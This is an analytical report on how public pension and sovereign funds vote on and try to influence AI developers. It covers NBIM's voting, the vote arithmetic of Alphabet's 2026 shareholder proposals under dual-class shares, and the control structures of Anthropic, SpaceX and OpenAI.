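Norges Bank Investment Management supported all three shareholder proposals at Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for armies, intelligence agencies and companies. Two proposals concerned human rights and the third concerned political donations. ThePrint's *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review* (2026), a Bloomberg story, presents this as a sign that the fund is becoming more political under pressure from the Norwegian public. Amnesty and several political parties had criticised the fund's investment in Palantir. The fund's votes had little chance of changing the result, because it held 1.22% of the shares at the end of 2025 but only 0.89% of the votes, and the founders control the board.

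NBIM also voted to re-elect all seven of Palantir's directors and approved the executives' pay, which a fund campaigning against the company would be unlikely to do. *Norway: Sovereign wealth fund backs Microsoft over Israel human rights concerns* (Skjeseth, 2025) reports that NBIM had opposed a proposal on Microsoft's human rights due diligence six months earlier. Shareholders filed that proposal after reports that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's products for mass surveillance, and supporting it would probably have been popular in Norway. The three tests could explain both votes if Microsoft reports more about its due diligence than Palantir does, but NBIM could also have become more sensitive to public opinion between the votes. A brief explanation from NBIM of what it found lacking at Palantir would help to settle the question.

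Norway's fund has become less activist overall. IPE (2026), a pensions magazine, reports that NBIM, the fund's manager, supported 73 sustainability proposals in 2025, down from 160 in 2024, and that its rate of support fell from 34% to 23%. NBIM blames the quality of the proposals, many of which it considered misdirected or immaterial. It also says that some companies face conflicting proposals because markets are polarised.

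Much of the drop came from a fall in the number of such proposals on the fund's ballots, from 472 to 316. At the 2024 rate of support, the fund would have backed about 107 of the 316. The fall in proposals therefore accounts for roughly 53 of the 87 lost votes, and a lower rate of support accounts for the other 34. NBIM's explanation covers only those 34. It is plausible, since five filers submitted more than a third of the sustainability proposals in the first half of 2025, but the numbers would look the same if the fund had grown more cautious about American politics.

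### Testing a resolution on Google's outside audit

The same tests apply to a proposal directly about AI safety. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Google and five other companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under a voluntary White House accord. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Suppose a shareholder asks Alphabet, Google's parent, to publish the auditor's main findings each year along with the company's response, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker.

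The resolution should easily pass the materiality test because AI is central to Alphabet's business and NBIM's paper describes severe AI risks to companies and society. The fund has supported two proposals at Alphabet about harm from the misuse of the company's technology.

The resolution should also pass the test on prescription, because it asks for a summary of work that Alphabet has already promised to commission. If it named the auditor, listed the tests to run or barred Google from releasing a model until it had fixed every fault, NBIM would probably consider it too prescriptive. A tight deadline could also make it fail. An auditor hired in December may have little to report by a meeting the following summer, so the filer would do better to ask for publication after the first full review.

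The third test would be the difficult one. Alphabet's board could reply that it has hired an auditor, as the 2023 paper recommends, and that no significant gap remains. The paper would give that reply some support, because Tangen and Ihenacho want companies to give information to auditors but don't ask companies to publish the auditors' conclusions. Similar reasoning may explain why NBIM refused to ask for AI oversight in the audit committee's charter.

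The filer's best answer is that hiring an auditor does not tell shareholders what the auditor found. The guidelines support reasonable disclosure of a company's governance and risk exposure, and the paper says that stakeholders should be able to assess how AI systems may affect them. NBIM also compares companies with their peers, so it would notice if Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which made the same commitment, published their auditors' findings and Google did not.

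The fund's vote would therefore depend on what Alphabet had already published. If Alphabet had disclosed only the auditor's name, the fund would probably vote for the resolution. If it had released a vague two-page summary, the fund might well vote against, even though shareholders would still know very little about the safety of Google's models.

### Other public funds

Few American public funds have any rule on AI. According to *AI Stewardship in Motion*, none of the 25 largest US public pension funds mentioned AI in their voting policies in February 2026. Two smaller funds, the San Francisco Employees' Retirement System and the Vermont Pension Investment Commission, did, and both want companies to disclose how the board oversees AI and how directors keep up with it.

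San Francisco's policy is generally not to base votes on a company's AI oversight unless there has been a material incident. If poor oversight has caused material harm to shareholders, the fund may vote against the directors responsible. Vermont reviews directors case by case after a similar event. Both policies apply only after shareholders have been harmed. Neither would clearly cover the harm that most concerns a universal owner, which is harm to other companies that leaves the developer's share price intact.

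Railpen's policy covers more, listing misinformation, discrimination, privacy violations, emissions and job losses among the harms of AI. It allows a vote against the responsible director where there is evidence of "egregious social impact" together with inadequate governance, even if shareholders have not lost money. Railpen will also consider supporting resolutions on board oversight, human rights and misinformation. It suggests that some boards may need a separate committee for AI and other technology, whereas NBIM leaves the structure to the company. However, Railpen's rule on directors also applies only after serious harm, and it sets no standard for testing a model before release.

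Other American funds have started by meeting with companies. In 2025 CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, spoke to executives about AI's effect on workers at 18 companies in industries such as retail, restaurants and healthcare. It also pressed utilities and regulators about coal plants that are staying open to power data centres. Connecticut's pension funds are asking companies how AI affects jobs. None of this work concerns the safety of AI models, though teachers and state employees have good reason to care about employment and climate.

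*AI Stewardship in Motion* describes no Danish or Canadian public fund. Canada's CPP Investments helped write the call, quoted earlier, for large investors to promote responsible AI, but the call is too general for a company to know from it how the fund will vote. According to the brief, European and British investors lead the field, partly because of the law. The EU's AI Act requires some AI governance, and European rules give investors more room to treat social harm as part of their duty.

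Policies are only a rough guide to votes. *Investor Views on AI Oversight* (Stewart and Meng, 2025), a study for the research firm Morningstar, finds that AI proposals win more support than proposals on other environmental, social and governance themes, but that asset managers differ greatly in how they vote on them. In the 2025 season, eight of 18 AI proposals won more than 20% of the independent vote, which excludes insiders, and five of those won more than 30%.

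### Does anyone follow Norway's lead?

The best evidence that Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) changes companies is its own study of its climate engagement. Staff used AI to analyse notes from 32,000 company meetings over ten years and identified 59 companies that the fund had specifically asked to adopt a net zero target. They compared these with two groups that the fund had not approached: companies matched on industry, size and emissions, and high emitters that had narrowly missed the fund's threshold for engagement. NBIM reports that 17% of the 59 adopted science-based targets, a higher rate than in either comparison group.

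Companies just below the threshold were a sensible comparison group, because they should resemble those just above it. But 17% of 59 is only ten companies. If the rate without engagement had been 10%, the fund's meetings would account for about four extra targets. NBIM may also have discussed targets mainly with companies that seemed ready to adopt one. And a fund can easily see whether a company has set a net zero target, because the promise is public and the subject is familiar. It would have much more trouble telling whether an AI developer had improved its safety tests.

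Companies report that investors have some influence on them. Researchers at the University of Zürich worked with NBIM to survey its portfolio companies about risks from the loss of nature, and nearly 400 replied. More than half of those that investors had approached on the subject said the contact had affected their strategic and operational decisions. The question covered investors in general, not NBIM specifically, and companies answering a survey backed by a large shareholder may give answers that please it.

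NBIM's early announcements might also sway other investors. Nolan wrote that the campaign for proposal 11 gained momentum after the fund declared its support. Ihenacho believes that others take notice when NBIM publishes its votes, although each voting page carries a disclaimer that the fund does not intend to influence how others vote. Comparing the results of proposals that NBIM supports with those it doesn't would be a misleading measure of its influence, because the fund tends to choose better-drafted proposals, which would attract more votes anyway. NBIM is working with researchers at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne and HEC Lausanne to find out whether its announcements change voting results and, eventually, companies' decisions. Its report on 2025 describes the study's purpose but gives no findings.

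The fund may have more influence when it persuades the firms that advise other shareholders. It spent three years working with other asset managers to win support for paying American chief executives in simple, long-held shares. In 2025 ISS, one of these advisory firms, changed its US policy to view such awards favourably, and NBIM says this removed a key obstacle for companies that shared NBIM's view. Others were pressing for the same change, so the fund can't take all the credit. If ISS adopted a similar policy in favour of publishing AI audits, that policy would reach many investors who never read NBIM's voting pages.

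## Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting and the founders' votes

Every shareholder proposal at Alphabet's meeting on 5 June 2026 failed. Proposal 11, which Norway's fund had supported, won 6% of the vote. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold more than half of the votes, so it would have failed even if every other investor had backed it. Anyone who wants to know what the other investors think about AI at Alphabet therefore has to estimate how they voted.

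### How 6.9% of the shares outvote the rest

Alphabet has three classes of shares. Class A trades on the stock market as GOOGL and carries one vote per share. Class C trades as GOOG and carries no vote. Class B carries ten votes per share, does not trade, and belongs almost entirely to insiders. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, provides the figures in the table. They are for 6 April 2026, the date that determined who could vote.

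| Class | Shares | Votes | Part of all shares | Part of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (one vote) | 5.82 billion | 5.82 billion | 48.1% | 41.1% |
| B (ten votes) | 0.84 billion | 8.36 billion | 6.9% | 58.9% |
| C (no vote) | 5.46 billion | 0 | 45.0% | 0% |

Under Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), a proposal needs a majority of the voting power represented at the meeting, with Classes A and B voting together. If every Class A share voted for a proposal and every Class B share voted against it, the proposal would lose by 5.8 billion votes to 8.4 billion. Page and Brin together hold 52.7% of all votes. Because some other shareholders did not vote, the founders' holdings came to about 60% of the votes counted in June. BlackRock, the largest outside holder, has 2.5% of all votes, and a public fund that owned 1.5% of each listed class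 would have 0.6%.

This control will not end soon. Class B shares carry ten votes each, so their holders need only an eleventh of the voting stock to match everyone else's votes, and they have about an eighth. They could convert more than a quarter of their shares into Class A, sell them, and still outvote all other shareholders. Alphabet also pays its staff in Class C shares, which dilute the founders' claim on profits but not their votes. According to the sponsors of a proposal for equal voting, Class C exists mainly because insiders' votes overrode other shareholders' opposition.

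The board defends the structure as protection from short-term pressure, which has allowed the company to invest heavily in AI. Founders with that protection could also delay an unsafe model even if that meant a bad quarter, or release one over the objections of every other shareholder.

### The ten proposals

The right-hand column of the table estimates what each proposal would have won without the Class B votes.

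| No. | Lead sponsor | Request | Result | Without Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Trillium ESG Global Equity Fund | Report on meeting climate commitments despite AI's energy demand | 7.3% | 23% |
| 6 | Inspire Investing | Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 5% |
| 7 | NorthStar's pension plan | One vote for every share | 31.1% | 96% |
| 8 | National Center for Public Policy Research | Report on lack of viewpoint diversity among leaders | 0.2% | 0.5% |
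| 9 | Heritage Foundation | Report on politicised partners in content moderation | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 10 | SOC Investment Group | Report on the effects of US immigration policy | 1.8% | 6% |
| 11 | Zevin Asset Management | Report on customer data and government misuse | 6.0% | 19% |
| 12 | Pension plan of the United Church of Canada | AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11% |
| 13 | Vancity Investment Management | Outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 29% |
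| 14 | National Legal and Policy Center | Annual report on improper use of outside data in AI | 12.2% | 38% |

No public fund was the lead sponsor of any of the ten shareholder proposals. Religious, labour and ethical investors filed six, and conservative groups filed the other four.

Proposal 11, on misuse by governments, and proposal 13 came closest to AI safety. Much of the case for proposal 13 concerned chatbot errors and the lawsuits they cause, but Vancity also warned of realistic fake video and of people no longer being able to tell what is true. Proposal 12 was for the audit committee to oversee AI risks to human rights, which might have led it to look at how Google tests its models. Proposal 14 was about privacy, copyright and business secrets. No sponsor asked for tests for dangerous capabilities, protection of model weights, incident reporting or a rule for halting training.

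Yet the board's reply to Vancity was largely about safety testing. The board said that Google's specialist team had run more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which testers tried to make its AI misbehave, that Gemini 3 had undergone the company's most comprehensive safety evaluations so far, and that Google works with outside evaluators such as Apollo Research. The board did not give the results of the exercises. A shareholder drafting a safety proposal could reasonably start by asking for them.

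### What the other shareholders wanted

Alphabet does not publish results by share class, so outsiders have to work them out. The usual method assumes that every Class B share voted as the board recommended. For a shareholder proposal,

*outside support = votes for ÷ (all votes counted − Class B votes)*

Shareholders cast 12.37 billion votes on these proposals, counting abstentions. Excluding 8.36 billion Class B votes leaves 4.01 billion. The equal voting proposal received 3.85 billion votes, or 31.1% of the total and 96% of the remainder. The AI data proposal received 1.51 billion, or 12.2% of the total and 38% of the remainder. As a rule of thumb, each percentage point in Alphabet's official results corresponds to about three points of support among non-Class B votes.

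The vote totals come from the form that Alphabet filed with the SEC on 11 June. If abstentions are left out, they match Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), which gives 31.2% support for the equal voting proposal and 12.3% for the AI data proposal.

The method gives an upper estimate of outside support. If some Class B holders voted for a proposal, it counts their votes as outsiders' votes. If some did not vote, it subtracts votes that nobody cast, which understates the size of the outside group and overstates its support. Directors and executives hold 92.2% of Class B, so most of the uncertainty is about the remaining 650 million votes. If none of those votes were cast, outside support was 82% for equal voting and 32% for the AI data proposal. If all of them were cast in favour, it was 80% and 21%. There is therefore little doubt that most outsiders supported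 equal voting, but their support for the AI data proposal could have been anywhere from about a fifth to nearly two fifths.

These estimates also cover only the Class A shareholders who voted, who held about 69% of that class's votes. Funds cannot vote their Class C shares. An official breakdown by share class would remove most of the guesswork. PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* reproduces a 2026 proposal asking Meta to publish such a breakdown from 2027. Westcott (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*, describes a bill that Representative Sean Casten introduced in July to require one from every company with more than one class of stock.

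Outside shareholders were willing to oppose the board on other matters. Excluding Class B shares, support falls from 81% to an estimated 41% for executive pay, and from 85% to 54% for re-electing the chair, John Hennessy. Low support for an AI proposal therefore probably reflects shareholders' views of the proposal rather than general deference to the board.

The most popular AI proposal came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) reports that proposals on social topics from groups opposed to ESG investing averaged only 2% support at technology companies. The center's proposal on AI data did far better than that, so investors seem to have given more weight to the request than to its sponsor.

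### Founders' votes or investors' doubts

A comparison with Amazon can separate the effect of the founders' votes from investors' own reluctance, because Amazon has a single class of stock with one vote per share (Amazon, *2026 Proxy Statement*, 2026). At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes. In 2026, investors asked Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to report how each would keep its climate promises as AI's energy demand grows (Raimonde, *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*, 2026). The newsletter post *Meta AGM Results* removes Zuckerberg's votes in the same way as the estimates for Alphabet.

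| Company | Official result | Without the founders' class |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 18.4% | No such class |
| Alphabet | 7.4% | 23% |
| Meta | 6.9% | 22% |

Amazon's figure includes the ordinary shares of its founder, Jeff Bezos, so support among its other shareholders may have been a little higher. Outside investors thus gave the request similar support at all three companies. The founders' votes explain why the official results at Alphabet and Meta were so much lower, but without them the proposal would still have fallen more than 25 points short of a majority. The founders were the only obstacle to equal voting, since an estimated 85% of Meta's other shareholders wanted it too.

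Investors have several reasons to withhold support. All three companies replied that they already publish enough about climate. Raimonde notes that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have retreated from such proposals, and that ESG investing has faced a political backlash. Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser, thinks investors are unwilling to overrule a board unless the proposal's sponsor has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. It suggests that some shareholders opposed Alphabet's audit committee proposal because such committees already have too much to do.

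Glass Lewis also cites a proposal for a workers' advisory council on AI at Amazon, which received 0.001% of the vote. That result is poor evidence of investors' views, because someone seems to have raised the proposal at the meeting itself, after most investors had already voted. Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) lists five shareholder proposals, while Amazon's proxy statement contained only four. Proposals raised this way tend to get very few votes. Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) records one that received 8,959 votes out of 12.8 billion.

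Glass Lewis calculates that AI proposals at the three companies averaged 21.4% support in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The latest fall overstates the loss of support. Without the workers' council proposal, the 2026 average is about 8.5%. Support for resubmitted proposals hardly changed: the data proposal went from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta, and the climate proposal at Amazon went from 20.1% to 18.4%. The average fell further because new proposals, such as the one on water, received little support.

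The steeper fall, between 2024 and 2025, is harder to explain. Westcott finds that support for environmental and social proposals in general weakened for four years before levelling off in 2026, and the AI proposals shifted towards energy and water. The average also depends on which companies investors file at. A proposal that a fifth of outside shareholders support counts as 20% at Amazon but about 6.5% at Alphabet. Removing the founders' votes and leaving out the workers' council raises the 2026 average to roughly 22%.

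Four of the ten AI proposals behind that average concerned climate or water, and two concerned data for training models. The others dealt with chatbot privacy, misinformation, board oversight and the workers' council. Amazon kept another, on responsible AI, off its ballot. A proposal to publish safety test results might get around 30% support among outsiders, as those on misinformation and data did, but none of these votes was on such a proposal.

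### What a losing vote can still do

Proposals for equal voting rights at Alphabet won about 31% of the vote in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Nearly all outside shareholders were in favour in the years for which estimates have been published, but the founders still have ten votes a share. If near-unanimous support from outside shareholders hasn't changed that, a 38% vote on AI data is unlikely to worry the founders much.

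It was also a demand that the founders give up power, and they might concede smaller things more easily. Kelly Poole of As You Sow, the campaign group behind some of the climate proposals, told Raimonde that the percentage matters less than the chance to signal concern and inform other investors. Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, said drawing attention to a risk may affect share prices. That could matter even to a founder whom nobody can outvote. Raimonde reports that, under pressure from investors, FedEx reviewed its severance pay for executives and Netflix began to hold annual elections for all directors. Both changes were to ordinary governance rules, which are easier to write and check than a standard for testing AI.

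Investors for Paris Compliance, a Canadian group that tried to hold banks and large polluters to their voluntary climate promises, was more pessimistic. When it closed in May 2026, it concluded that investor pressure "only works at the margins" without broader legal and regulatory action. AI developers' safety commitments are also often voluntary.

A proposal also gives its sponsor a modest gain regardless of the vote, because the board has to answer in public. In opposing proposal 12, Alphabet's directors stated that the whole board oversees AI risk, including risks to human rights. If a serious failure later showed that they had never discussed the subject, shareholders could cite that statement against them.

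The founders' votes can also stop a losing proposal from returning. Under SEC rules, a company may leave a proposal off later ballots if it received less than 5% of the vote. At Alphabet, a proposal needs about 15% support from outside shareholders to reach 5% overall. Proposal 12 fell short with an estimated 11% of the outside vote, which would have been enough at a company with one vote per share.

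### Where Alphabet's risk committee came from

By April 2025 Alphabet had agreed to create a risk and compliance committee, and its board did so in October. The board later cited the committee as a reason to reject proposal 12. The proposal could not have prompted the committee's creation, because its text includes a complaint about changes the board made to committee charters that October. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* is therefore wrong to treat the committee as a sign that the proposal influenced the company before the vote.

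The committee came from a lawsuit led by two public pension funds, one for Detroit's police officers and firefighters and one for the employees of Bucks County, Pennsylvania. They sued Alphabet's leaders on the company's behalf in 2021, alleging that the board had for over a decade failed to deal with the risk that Google was breaking competition law. Scott+Scott's *Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025), a filing by the funds' lawyers, quotes the defendants' counsel telling the judge that the committee was "a hundred percent this lawsuit". Both sides had reason to credit the settlement for the committee because they wanted the judge to approve it, but the timing supports their account. In the 2026 proxy statement, Hennessy's letter to shareholders presents the committee as evidence of the board's commitment to oversight and does not mention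 the suit.

Alphabet also promised to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years. Scott+Scott says this is nearly four times what the company spent preparing for regulation in the previous three years. But it averages only $50 million a year, a little over an hour of Alphabet's 2025 revenue. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reports that the court will keep overseeing how Alphabet carries out the settlement, which gives the promise more force than an advisory vote could.

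The committee may do little for AI safety. It oversees legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, and the board says this includes AI risks "as needed". It met once in 2025. Its three members also make up the audit committee, although Scott+Scott argue that a separate committee will stop compliance from competing with accounting for directors' attention. The sponsors of proposal 12 say the October changes also removed civil and human rights from the committees' charters, where they had been since 2020.

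Two fairly small pension funds obtained a new board committee from a company whose founders can defeat any shareholder proposal. They did so by going to court, where the founders' extra votes didn't matter. But the funds needed a plausible claim of legal wrongdoing, and government competition cases had already produced much of the evidence, including more than a million pages of documents that Google had given the Texas attorney general. A fund worried that Google tests its AI models too little would have no comparable evidence.

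## Anthropic's flotation and the limits of a minority stake in an AI developer

Anthropic sold its first public shares in November 2026 at $83 each. As at Alphabet, ordinary shareholders cannot win a vote that the founders oppose. But an outside trust, not the founders, chooses most of Anthropic's directors. The company is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider people other than shareholders.

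### Who decides what

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
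| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and most other questions put to shareholders. It also elects three of the seven directors, while the trust elects the other four, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). A public fund can take part in the general vote, but Anthropic warns in the filing that Class A holders' votes will usually have no effect on the result.

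Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting Class N shares, and Anthropic has put roughly another 5% into its own charitable fund. Because about a third of the stock has no vote, a public fund that bought 1% of the company in Class A shares would have about 0.75% of the general vote, compared with a little over 0.4% for a similar stake in Alphabet. The larger share of the vote has no practical value while one shareholder holds 50.1% of it.

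Anthropic's founders can sell stock without losing control of the company, whereas Larry Page and Sergey Brin would lose control of Alphabet if they sold enough, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. New stock cannot dilute Class F, and a founder can give away 98% of a personal holding and still help decide how Class F votes are cast. Each founder has pledged to give away 80%. That would leave them with much less to lose from an expensive safety measure, but it would also weaken the link between their control and the company's financial results. The founders may keep some of the votes on shares they give away, since Dario Amodei, the chief executive, holds irrevocable proxies over the shares of two charities, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

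If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. Outside investors could then decide the result, although the founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly a seventh of the class. A public fund shouldn't expect such deadlocks often, because seven founders voting yes or no cannot tie unless someone abstains. The Class F share disappears once the company has had fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days. If three remain, two of them could still cast a majority of the general vote.

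Even then, Class A holders would not control the board, because the trust's share has no expiry date. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, adds that the board would split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. If each group included one shareholder-elected director, shareholders would need three annual meetings to replace all three.

### How much power the trust has

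The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Four were filled at the time of the October filing: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. Trustees choose their successors and serve renewable one-year terms. Anthropic lists AI safety as one area of expertise it wants on the trust, but none of the four is known mainly for work on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety.

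*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a model too dangerous to release, their main remedy would be to replace directors, and the new directors could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. That could take longer than releasing the model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to refer such decisions to the board.

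The trust may get some warning. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rule in the pre-flotation charter that required notice to the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The post also shows how an empty seat can weaken the trust. The trust had the right to a board majority, but in early October, five months after one of its directors resigned, it had filled only three of its four seats. That left three trust directors and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie.

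Before the flotation, critics worried more that investors could abolish the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or change it, under terms the company had not published. In June, Fortune (2026) described a Harvard Law School paper that found a supermajority of investors could end it. Under the new structure, Mowshowitz writes, the founders can overrule the trust if employees agree. The trust is therefore less exposed to outside investors who want faster growth, but it isn't independent of the people it oversees.

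The flotation made the arrangement easier to examine. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, still criticised the trust's power to block major decisions under undisclosed rules. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements as exhibits to its prospectus. These give a public fund more information about who controls the company than investors request in most shareholder proposals on AI.

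### Inspecting records

The pension funds that sued Alphabet could use evidence from government competition cases. A fund concerned about Anthropic's safety tests would probably have to find its own evidence. Delaware's corporation law lets a shareholder with any number of shares ask to inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. If the company refuses, the shareholder can go to court.

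Since 2025, the right to inspect company records has mainly covered formal documents, such as board minutes and the papers directors received. It usually doesn't cover emails or internal test logs. The fund must also show a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, which could come from a serious incident or a whistleblower's account but not from a general belief that AI is dangerous.

At Anthropic, the most useful records would be those of the board's safety and risk committee. According to Reuters, its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee's records might show whether directors saw the results of dangerous-capability tests before approving a release, or whether anyone told them about a failed test. The company can insist on confidentiality, so the fund might learn something alarming and be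 unable to tell other investors.

A small public fund has used this right successfully. The retirement fund for employees of Lebanon County, Pennsylvania, asked the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen for records about its handling of opioids. In 2020 Delaware's Supreme Court upheld an order to provide them and ruled that the fund did not first have to show it could win a later lawsuit. The fund then sued the directors, and in 2023 the same court revived the suit after a judge had dismissed it. But the fund could point to years of government investigations into opioid sales. An investor who suspects weak testing of an AI model would rarely have as much evidence.

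### Suing over the public benefit

Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider harm to the rest of a universal owner's portfolio, but no court will require them to. Anthropic's directors must consider at least the people harmed.

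Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed benefit corporation can sue to enforce this duty only if they together own at least 2% of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Two percent of Anthropic would have cost about $30 billion at the offer price, so the $2 million test applies. About 24,000 shares would meet it, which almost any state pension fund could afford. People injured by an unsafe model cannot bring this kind of suit unless they also own enough shares, although they may have other claims. Public funds are therefore among the few bodies that could sue over the balancing duty with the general public in mind.

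Winning a lawsuit would be much harder than qualifying to bring one. Under the statute, directors meet their balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. A board that read worrying test results, discussed them and released the model anyway would probably win, while a board that never asked for the results would have a weaker defence. Even if the fund won, directors would be unlikely to pay damages, because the statute does not treat a failure to balance as bad faith or disloyalty unless they had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. An order to reconsider a decision is a more realistic aim. A fund's lawyers would also check the charter for clauses on where shareholders may sue and what directors can be liable for.

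The duty can also work against safety. Shareholders who think Anthropic has delayed a profitable model for too long could bring the same claim, arguing that the board gave too little weight to their financial interests. The standard that protects the board when a release looks careless also protects it when it delays a release out of caution. Directors of a benefit corporation therefore have a good legal defence if they spend money on safety, but outsiders have only a weak means of forcing them to do so.

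Delaware also requires a benefit corporation to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. A fund could ask Anthropic to publish the findings of outside safety evaluations in that report. This would cost less than a lawsuit, and the company would find it awkward to argue that safety is irrelevant to its stated purpose.

### What to ask for before buying

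A fund has more bargaining power before it buys than afterwards, especially in a private funding round. Singapore's sovereign fund GIC helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan joined one in 2025. Investors on that scale can negotiate contracts, so a public fund could ask for regular briefings on safety tests, prompt notice of serious incidents, access for an independent evaluator, or advance notice of any change to the company's rules for halting training. In return, it might have to accept confidentiality and restrictions on trading, since news of a failed test could move the share price.

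Investors can gain influence over Anthropic through contracts even without votes, as its suppliers have. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought $26 billion of non-voting stock alongside the public offering. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts cover when Anthropic can draw on financing, which chip deliveries release money and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A public investor could in principle tie money to an outside safety audit in the same way, if Anthropic wanted the money enough to agree.

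Buyers in Anthropic's flotation could only accept the price and the charter or stay away, and the company raised about $81 billion from them. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that the company's public-benefit duty might lead some investors to value the shares less. The shares closed their second day at $88.91, 7% above the offer price. That gives no sign that buyers stayed away, though nobody can observe what shares in an ordinary corporation with the same business would have fetched.

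### SpaceX and OpenAI

The owners of the other two large AI start-ups have also kept control away from the stock market, by quite different means.

| | Anthropic | SpaceX, owner of xAI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares on a stock exchange | Yes | Yes | No |
| Legal form | Delaware benefit corporation | Texas corporation | Delaware benefit corporation |
| Who can choose most directors | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elon Musk | OpenAI Foundation |
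| Special body with power over safety | Trust, through its directors | None comparable | Foundation's safety committee |

Musk controls SpaceX through shares with extra votes. The company moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Texas allows companies to set a 3% minimum stake for shareholders suing on their behalf. If SpaceX did so and was worth $2 trillion, plaintiffs would need $60 billion of its stock. The Norwegian fund's $1.24 billion holding in June was about a fiftieth of that. Texas also lets companies with enough ties to the state require anyone who files a proposal to hold a larger stake and run a costly campaign for other shareholders' support. Neither limit applies automatically, so a fund has to check the company's articles and bylaws.

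SpaceX's directors have no duty to balance profit against a public benefit. xAI's directors had one when it began as a Nevada benefit corporation, but the company had given up that status by May 2024, as CNBC reported over a year later. Anthropic could not drop its public benefit purpose so quietly now that it has public shareholders. The board would have to propose any change to the charter, and shareholders would then have to vote on it. The trust can choose a majority of the board, and the founders hold a majority of the shareholder votes.

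OpenAI's overseers have a more direct say over releases. Stokel-Walker reports that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove every director. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. If it does not, the decision rests with the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a substitute. The committee's power appears in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025. The state obtained this safeguard as the supervisor of a charity, and its pension funds could hardly have won it as shareholders.

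The foundation's independence is open to doubt because many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, whom the foundation appointed in September 2026, attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. If OpenAI lists its shares under the present rules, public funds will be able to buy them but will have no say in choosing its directors.

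### Letters against unequal votes

Public pension funds have objected to founder control for years, often through the Council of Institutional Investors, an American association in which they are prominent members. The council wants every share to have one vote, and it asks companies that go public with unequal votes to end them within seven years. Anthropic's founders' share has no expiry date and could last for decades.

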